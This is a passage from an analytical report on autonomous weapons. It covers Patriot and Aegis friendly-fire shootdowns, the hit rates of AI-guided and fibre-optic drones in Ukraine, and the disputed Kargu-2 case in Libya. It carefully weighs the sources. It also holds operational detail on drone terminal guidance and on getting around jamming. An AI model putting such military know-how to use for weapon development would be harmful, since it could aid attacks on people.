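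US forces have had LRASM on bombers since 2018 and on carrier aircraft since 2019. In 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling of the contract for LRASM and the land-attack missile it is based on to about $9.5 billion. That same year Germany ordered Norway's Joint Strike Missile, which also compares what its infrared camera sees with stored images of ships. The Tomahawk is also getting an anti-ship version again. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported in 2016 that the Navy planned to start developing one in 2017, and the Navy has since bought seekers for it. Unlike the earlier anti-ship version, the new one has a satellite link, so its users can redirect it in flight.

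### Looking for tanks: Brimstone and LOCAAS

Britain designed the Brimstone missile to stop columns of Soviet tanks. Its small radar compares the echoes from vehicles with stored patterns. A pilot could fire several missiles towards an area containing armour, and each would search for a vehicle and attack it. The pilot did not have to see the tanks or fly close to their guns. In a war in central Europe, almost any armoured column beyond the front line would have been hostile.

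The Royal Air Force received Brimstone in 2005 and was soon fighting in Afghanistan, where the enemy had no tanks and used the same pickups and motorcycles as civilians. Radar can show that an object is a vehicle but not who is in it, and British rules required a person to identify each target. Britain therefore paid to put a human decision back into the weapon. In 2008 it ordered a version that also follows a laser spot, so that aircrew could mark the exact vehicle and move the spot away if a civilian appeared.

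Britain kept the radar mode, however. In Libya in September 2011, British aircraft fired a salvo of the older radar-only missiles at armoured vehicles in the desert. The RAF had the same seeker in both wars but trusted it only in Libya, where nothing else around the targets looked like them.

The US Air Force never fielded the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition. It would have searched a wide area for tanks, using a laser to measure their shapes and software to recognise them, and attacked without human approval. It appealed because one aircraft could release many cheap munitions against vehicles that nobody had located precisely. Jacques's calculations on false attacks, described in the previous section, concern this kind of weapon.

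Its cancellation is weak evidence that the Air Force distrusted it, because programmes are also cancelled over cost, delays and competition from other weapons. The Air Force had already cancelled Tacit Rainbow, which would have circled in search of radars much as the Harpy does, so having a distinctive target was not enough to protect a weapon from cancellation.

American planners were more comfortable with munitions that chose their targets from a group of vehicles a person had already found. CNAS (2021) describes an Army missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over such a group, where each would seek its own armoured vehicle.

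### Defences with seconds to react

Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases are the longest-running case of machines that fire without a human decision on each target, though they are not strike weapons. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing them in 2015. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, names the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the American examples.

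The Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a radar-guided gun that searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, tracks them and opens fire. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second crosses the last two kilometres in under seven seconds. No crew can reliably notice it, discuss it and press a button in that time. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles struck the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode and could not fire by itself. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away.

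Automatic fire has also hit friendly forces. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett fired at metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The crew ejected safely. Navies kept the gun after both accidents, presumably because a ship without it would be worse off.

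Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, defends a much larger area. It combines radar tracks, shows them to the crew and guides the ship's missiles. The captain can leave each launch to a person or let Aegis fire at whatever fits rules set in advance. The automatic setting is for mass attacks, when dozens of missiles might arrive too fast for people to handle one by one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

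The US Army's ground-based Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and the crew sees each classification as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been at that height, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for a person to control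 each step. The Army came home confident in the automatic mode. Hawley's 1992 paper warning about overreliance had no effect, and the Army went on to cut crews' training and experience.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

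The RAF's board of inquiry found many contributory factors, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out:

- Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on types from all over the world and not on those Iraq had. A descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit.
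- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
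- Planners had routed returning aircraft without taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

The American inquiry was less critical of the crew and gave a narrower account of the cause. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent. According to both inquiries, the crew fired, so a person may well have made the decision to engage, but based on a symbol that the crew had learned to trust.

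After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby. It could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

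Central Command, by contrast, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but that the public summary didn't explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He argues that the safeguard itself caused the launch, because it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

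The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success, since Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas and had probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, killing three airmen. That is about 1 shootdown per 20,000 sorties, yet 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, an example of the base-rate effect described in the previous section. The board found that a largely automatic protocol, which heavy missile attacks would have required, suited these conditions poorly, and it called for more operator control. It also blamed weak links between air-defence units and the poor performance of the identification system, which exercises had already exposed.

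In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition "ruled the skies". The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado because they could defend themselves against missiles that home on radars, and the F/A-18 because they were trying to intercept ballistic missiles.

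The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classification, but it did not lengthen training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests. Hawley would keep the automatic mode, which he thinks is necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, but he argues that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and intervening in the one minute that matters. Later experiments on automation bias examine this problem more closely.

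### When the captain decides

This kind of error still occurs when a person makes the decision. On 22 December 2024, hours after American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

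The captain made the decision to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found that decision wrong given all the information he had, but that information was flawed. The ship's identification system was malfunctioning, and the sailors on watch did not know it. The data link that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out. Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which affected other ships.

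American Homefront Project (2025) compares the case with that of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed they were watching a fighter descend to attack, but Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing. Gettysburg's captain acted on faulty information, while the Vincennes crew misread data that was correct. A human decision is therefore a safeguard only if the person has good information and enough time to doubt it.

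### Where armed forces accepted autonomy

| Weapon | What it could confuse with a target | Time for a person to decide | What its owners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Other radars on similar frequencies | Minutes, unless the radar switches off | Bought it and kept it |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Neutral ships and other warships | An hour or more | Withdrew it |
| LRASM | Neutral ships and other warships | An hour or more | Still buying it, with a person choosing the ship |
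| Brimstone | Civilian vehicles | Usually minutes | Added a laser for Afghanistan |
| Phalanx | Friendly aircraft, debris | Seconds | Kept the automatic mode, under supervision |
| Patriot | Friendly aircraft | About a minute, often less | Kept the automatic mode but restricted firing |

Armed forces have mostly let machines choose their targets when those targets were distinctive, when few civilians were near, or when a person would have been too slow. Lack of time is a reason to accept mistakes, but it doesn't prevent them, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, by CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, recommends starting with ships' self-defence and underwater weapons because distinctive targets and having few civilians nearby prevent mistakes.

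Jamming is now the most common argument for autonomy, but it explains few of the older weapons. The Harpy's buyers wanted a weapon that could wait for targets, navies wanted speed, and Brimstone's designers wanted to protect pilots and hit many tanks at once. Of these weapons, only LRASM was made autonomous mainly out of fear of jamming, and the Navy still left the choice of ship to a person. That makes LRASM more like the lock-on drone in the previous section than the self-targeting one. AI-equipped drones in Ukraine also face heavy jamming, but they have to find targets on land, where far more objects resemble the target than at sea.

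Armed forces also differ in how much autonomy they accept. Scharre and Horowitz describe a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a vessel passes, with nobody choosing the vessel or watching the attack. The United States had such mines for years before retiring them, while Russia and China still had theirs in service in 2015.

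## Hit rates reported from the war in Ukraine

Most published hit rates from Ukraine are estimates given in interviews. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) provides one of the few actual counts. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas whose pilots steered their drones by hand over a radio link. He reports that in 43 percent of the team's sorties, the drone hit its intended target and the warhead exploded.

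### Why FPV drones miss

Enemy jamming caused 31 percent of the team's sorties to fail, more than half of all failures. Ukrainian jammers switched on without warning caused about 3 percent to fail, and interference from other drones on the same frequency caused at least 3 percent more. In about 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead didn't explode. Roughly 10 percent failed for other reasons, including dead batteries and pilots flying into trees and power lines.

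Even without jamming, a drone can lose its radio link as it descends, because hills and buildings get between it and an operator who may be 10 kilometres away. Pilots who expect to lose the picture sometimes fly the drone higher, point it at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way. This is much less accurate against something as small as a doorway.

FPV drones are also hard to fly. Hobbyists developed them for racing and aerobatics, and they can't really hover. Ukraine's basic course for pilots takes about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job. Moving targets are harder to hit. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, explains that a pilot chasing a vehicle from behind has time to react, while one who approaches it head-on or from the side has to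 predict where it will be. Bondar also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

How much software can help depends on where the jammers are. According to Bondar, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot loses the drone only on its final approach. They also use more powerful jammers that cover much larger areas and can cut the link before the pilot has seen a target.

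### How software finishes the flight

Manufacturers told Bondar that the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine. Once the pilot confirms a target on the video and switches on the lock, the software steers the drone, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link holds. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports that software of this kind flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, so a jammer with a reach of 300 metres has little effect on a drone that locked on from farther away. The VGI-9 also has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, after which the pilot takes over again and looks for a target.

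Camera-based navigation helps a drone work out where it is when jamming blocks satellite navigation, by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images and terrain data. Ukraine's long-range drones need something like this to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, but people choose the targets beforehand. The Lyutyi drone has reportedly made up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Its operators received a plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission, and at the time of Bondar's study they still flew most of the final approach by hand.

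### The published rates

A widely repeated set of figures comes from Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a defence-technology accelerator that Ukraine's government set up. In July 2024 he told Reuters (in a story carried by NDTV) that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He predicted that AI-guided FPV drones could reach about 80 percent, though his job was to promote the technology.

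Eight months later, Bondar reported a similar number as an observed result. She wrote that ordinary drones succeeded around 10 to 20 percent of the time and drones with autonomous navigation around 70 to 80 percent. She based this on the agreement of several interviewees from different military organisations and companies. They may have been repeating one another, because the industry is small and Makarchuk's prediction had been public since the previous summer. Their agreement would be good evidence if each of them had kept separate records.

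Manufacturers more often advertise what their systems can do than how often they succeed. The makers of ZIR, an add-on camera and computer, told Bondar that it locks on from a kilometre away, strikes within about 90 centimetres of its aim point and can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. For the VGI-9, the stated maximum vehicle speed is 80 kilometres an hour. The Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter from a company linked to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, reportedly scores direct hits more than 70 percent of the time. *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a November 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, includes a more cautious claim from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian software company. Its chief operating officer said the company's systems had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many logistics targets.

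Skilled pilots can reach similar rates by hand. In an interview excerpted in Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is*, the speaker puts the hit rate at 70 to 80 percent for the best FPV pilots and 40 to 50 percent for mid-range pilots.

| Reported hit rate | What it describes | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | FPV units in mid-2024 | An official's estimate | NDTV |
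| About 80% | AI-guided FPV drones | The same official's prediction | NDTV |
| 10–20% | Drones without autonomous navigation | Interviews | CSIS |
| 70–80% | Drones with autonomous navigation | Interviews | CSIS |
| 43%, or 20–30% including refused missions | One hand-steered FPV team, 2024–25 | A team member's count | Jajcay |
| 70–80% | The best FPV pilots | One interviewee's estimate | Isegoria |

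### How many drones had the software

Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, by Bondar's count, or about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones contracted that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher. It probably was, since NORDA alone had sold drone makers more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software by November 2024 and delivered more than 10,000 of them.

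Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on half of the drones bought in 2025, but Ukraine had not published a target. Breaking Defense reckoned that a million such drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". This is far too high, because if half of a fleet hits three or four times as often and the other half doesn't change, the fleet makes only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

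AI-guided drones probably made up well under half of the FPV drones delivered to Ukraine's military in 2025, though their number is unclear. *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that the military expected 3 million FPV drones that year. In late November, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reported that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of guidance systems and that some of them were in thousands of drones. That suggests a total in the tens of thousands, or perhaps the low hundreds of thousands. NORDA has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 modules.

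### Testing the 70 to 80 percent figure

The size of the improvement depends on which pilots the software is compared with. Front-line operators told Bondar that cheap FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent with guidance is about 4.7 to 8 times the typical rate, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times the skilled pilots' rate. Bondar's summary is that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a starting point of about 20 percent, the top of her range for ordinary drones.

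Jajcay's 43 percent hit rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent if the total includes missions that his team refused because of weather, technical faults or jamming. He counts a hit only if the warhead explodes. Nearly one in five of the drones that reached their targets carried a dud, so even perfect guidance would have raised the team's rate only to about 81 percent. Software would have to bring between 86 and 99 percent of the drones to their targets to achieve a rate of 70 to 80 percent by that definition. Bondar's interviewees seem to have used a looser one. They expected a drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. A drone that hits a tank this way may only disable it.

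Better crews may have received the new drones first. In late 2024 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister told Reuters that the military was using AI systems in a targeted way in special operations, which suggests selected crews and carefully planned missions. Crews may also have used the software on easier targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, the drone-unit commander Heorhii Volkov says his team attacked a concealed vehicle and switched on the AI only after the first hit. He finds such systems most useful when a target is already burning and easy to see. The vast majority of Jajcay's sorties, flown without AI, were also against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck.

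But some crews saved the software for the hardest targets. NORDA's officer said it had made it worthwhile to attack jammer-protected equipment that previously took too many drones to hit. He added that the company couldn't always confirm these strikes on video, because jamming is heaviest around valuable targets. So there is the least evidence about the targets where the software should help most. Without confirmation, a hit may go uncounted or a miss may be assumed to be a hit.

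National totals give a rough check. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, or 27 percent of the 3 million FPV drones expected that year. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, says Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, which would make the rate at most 34 percent. Neither result is a true hit rate, because the strikes include repeated strikes by reusable bombers and leave out any that nobody filmed. Some of the drones delivered in 2025 were also still in storage at year's end or never took off. Even so, if half of the 3 million had carried AI guidance and hit 75 percent of the time, they alone would have hit more than 1.1 million times, well above the confirmed total for all drones. The simplest explanation is that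 far fewer than half had AI guidance, though a lower hit rate or many unfilmed strikes could also explain the gap.

Official figures for 2026 show many more drone strikes, but they don't show whether the hit rate improved. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists about 105,800 verified drone strikes in January and more than 200,000 in June. Ukraine also had many more drones to launch over that period. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) says Ukrainian industry can now make more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Officials also often cite the share of all strikes that drones carry out. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes this figure to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. The share measures how much the army relies on drones, and it would stay the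 same if drones hit their targets half as often but the army launched twice as many.

Oleksandr Pivnenko of Ukraine's National Guard came closer to claiming better performance when he wrote in Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) that in 2026 the frequency of hits had doubled and that of destroyed targets had more than quadrupled. But the National Guard was also changing its drones. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models, which a pilot steers through a cable, rose from about a fifth of the Guard's drones to 70 percent. Either the cable or better tactics may explain as much of the improvement as AI does. A commentator in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent success against Russian attacks much more to combining drones with infantry and artillery than to the drones themselves.

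Ukrainian units also have a reason to document hits, because they earn points for each confirmed strike and can exchange them for drones and other equipment, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). About 95 percent of drone units had joined the scheme by spring 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, EW systems and other equipment delivered to front* (2026). Officials check the videos, so inventing hits would be difficult. But units earn no points for reporting misses, and the scheme pushes crews towards targets that score well and show up clearly on camera.

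Finally, hit rates change over time. Makarchuk said in 2024 that the rate for FPV drones was constantly falling as jamming spread. Jammers had once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by that autumn they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Drone makers have since moved to digital radio links that change frequency, and Molloy finds that jamming along the front no longer covers the full range of frequencies in use. This also improves the odds for drones without AI, so the benefit of adding AI may be shrinking in some places. The effectiveness of long-range drones has fluctuated too. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* described a long and steep decline in the effectiveness of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range models.

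Armies would have reason to want the software even if it improved hit rates by much less than fourfold. Makarchuk put the cost of a simple targeting system at about $150 per drone, and Jajcay put the materials for a sortie at about $500. At those prices, the system pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by 30 percent, which for Jajcay's team would mean an increase from 43 to 56 percent.

### The case that the revolution had not arrived

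In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argued in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side had used AI-equipped drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. It cited Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition with an automatic lock-on mode. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years called them "raw". He said that they had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres. Three months earlier, Bondar had reported average recognition ranges of a kilometre in combat. The difference may be due to cameras, since many FPV drones carry cheap analogue ones.

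Front-line crews had similar complaints. A pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI his unit had tested performed poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Volkov said that trees confused it and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. Bad products caused some of the disappointment. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone-software company Twist Robotics, said that Ukrainian units began using AI-guided drones in large numbers in March 2024 but had lost interest by June, after another company sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his account is consistent with the prices of upgrades and drones. Crews who had paid for an upgrade that didn't work preferred to spend the money on another drone.

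According to the institute, the head of another Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that Russian jammers were placed along the front line instead of near the targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones after launch. Losing contact this early is a more serious problem for terminal guidance than bad software, because a pilot has to see a target before locking on to it.

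Since then, terminal guidance has become much more common. The newsletter Trench Art reports that FPV drones began to carry it on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that fly "middle strike" missions farther behind the front. These longer-range drones suit the technology better. The manufacturer who called it raw had said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organisation that supports drone training, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was most effective 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed targets such as radars and air defences. Crews generally avoided it at the front, where a drone could hit their own side by mistake.

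Pilots' accounts have changed too. In November 2025 a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. One hit doesn't establish a hit rate, and people in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needed improvement. But the institute's claim that neither side used such drones at scale is out of date, at least for terminal guidance.

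Trench Art goes further and argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay, which is hard to reconcile with the National Guard's current use of fibre-optic drones for most of its work. These drones carry a heavy spool of cable, and their main advantage over radio-controlled drones is that nobody can jam them.

### A person had already chosen the target

In almost all of these reports of better hit rates, a pilot or planner chose the target and software helped the drone reach it. Bondar's interviewees said last-mile guidance starts once the operator has confirmed a target. NORDA's software requires the pilot to select one first. Ukraine told Reuters in 2025 that a human must make any decision to strike. These figures therefore support automating the last stretch of the flight, but they are very little evidence of how software would perform if it also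 chose the target. It would then have to find a tank among all the other objects in view, rather than just track one that a pilot has pointed out. These accounts give no comparable hit rates for the few drones that have reportedly selected targets alone.

The limited evidence on target recognition is discouraging. Software that mistakes a puddle for a vehicle may waste one drone if a pilot is watching, but it would choose the wrong target if nobody was. Bondar is more optimistic and says AI spots decoys that fool people. She also says engineers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its camouflage, so its accuracy could fall between updates without the crew noticing.

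Terminal guidance doesn't help when jamming along the front line cuts the link before the pilot has seen a target. This is a fair argument for greater autonomy, and self-targeting drones did better in the simple model under those conditions. But crews can also get drones through the jamming with cruise control, relay drones that boost the signal, or cables. To show that software should choose the target, an army would need to compare self-targeting drones with those alternatives and count wrong targets as well as hits.

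The line between steering and choosing is also less clear in practice. Mex said his system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he places his mark two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts its aim to the car. This doesn't affect the choice of target if the car is alone on the road. If two cars are near the mark, the software may determine which one the drone hits, although the pilot would still report that a person picked the target. ZIR goes further by detecting possible targets automatically. A pilot who usually accepts its suggestions plays a smaller part in the choice than one who searches the video unaided.

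### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread about as thin as a human hair as it flies. The thread carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can steer, change targets or call off the attack until impact, which keeps a human in the loop.

Armies have used the same idea in wire-guided missiles for decades. Molloy dates the first documented Russian fibre-optic FPV drones in this war to 7 March 2024 and says Ukrainians had copied them a week later. One Ukrainian manufacturer told her his company had built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Russian forces later used fibre-optic drones to attack Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region, where the drones helped Russia retake most of the ground it had lost.

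Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. The Institute for the Study of War also found that both armies turned to fibre-optic cables after having trouble with machine vision. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that in 2026 Ukraine took less than four months to deliver nearly as many fibre-optic drones as in all of 2025.

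Cables also let pilots fly drones where radio signals can't reach, such as down corridors, into basements, or onto the ground beside a road, where a drone can wait for hours until a vehicle passes. The battery lasts longer because it doesn't have to power a radio transmitter, which uses a lot of energy. Several teams can fly at once without competing for frequencies. That competition had sometimes made Jajcay's team wait half an hour before take-off.

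Range was once the main limit on fibre-optic drones, but it is growing quickly. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres and of Russian attempts to reach 65. In November 2026, Safronov reported in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* that a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia. A drone may not be able to carry a reel that long into combat and still hit a target. The spool is heavy and bulky, so each extra kilometre reduces the explosives a drone can carry and makes it clumsier. Both sides are therefore fitting cables to fixed-wing drones, which can carry more. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) describes growing Russian use of one such model in several sectors of the front.

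The thread can also catch on trees, buildings and wreckage. Pilots can't easily circle a target or double back without tangling it, and several pilots whom Jajcay spoke to in 2024 and 2025 refused to use fibre-optic drones for such reasons. In the woods of Kursk the drones had to fly slowly to protect the thread, and Ukrainian soldiers shot many down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk so much discarded fibre covered the ground that it wound around the wheels and tracks of vehicles and stopped them.

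Fibre-optic drones were also more expensive. In mid-2025 one with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled drone of similar range, so it has to hit at least twice as often to be the better buy, and it isn't clear that it does. Fibre-optic drones are immune to jamming, but they can still crash, fail to detonate or be flown badly. Army Technology relays a report that they fail to hit their targets as much as 80 percent of the time, though this secondhand figure is no more reliable than the optimistic ones for AI.

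Fibre-optic drones weaken the argument that jamming forces an army to let software choose targets, at least within a few tens of kilometres of the pilot. Jamming also doesn't force this for a refinery 1,000 kilometres away, because planners can choose the refinery before launch. The argument is stronger for targets that move or hide beyond the reach of a cable, such as supply trucks and missile launchers. Fibre-optic drones also don't relieve the shortage of pilots, because each drone needs a pilot throughout its attack.

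## Case reports of strikes with and without a human decision

Public evidence about software choosing targets in combat is limited to a few incidents, and much of it comes from people with a stake in how those incidents are seen.

### Libya, 2020

In spring 2020, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord broke out of Tripoli with Turkish support and pursued the retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts issued a report on the fighting that listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter that dives into its target. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

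The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the panel's main passage. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

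The panel did not say for certain that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes, although many news reports treated the incident as the first such killing. The "or" in the panel's wording leaves open which weapon attacked which convoy. A missile that locks on to a chosen truck before launch doesn't need data connectivity either, so only the word "find" implies that the Kargu-2 searched for its own targets. In a second passage, quoted in an article that the ICRC also excerpts, the panel said that Haftar's units had suffered "significant casualties" under harassment from both kinds of weapon.

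STM's chief executive denied that the Kargu-2 attacks by itself and said an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the allegation. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* adds that the panel relied on sources whose names it kept confidential. Both men had commercial and reputational reasons to deny the allegation, but their denials are hard to disprove. The Kargu-2 has manual and automatic modes, and wreckage beside a burnt truck doesn't establish which one the operator used.

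The case for jamming as the motive is weak, because the drones the panel described as jammed were Haftar's. The government side's jammers might have interfered with its own drones, as sometimes happens in Ukraine, but the panel's passages do not mention this. Reach is a more plausible explanation, because fleeing trucks soon leave an operator's radio range. Nobody can say what autonomy added, because Haftar's troops were also under fire from heavy guns, rocket launchers and larger drones, and their losses cannot be attributed to the Kargu-2 in particular.

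### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024

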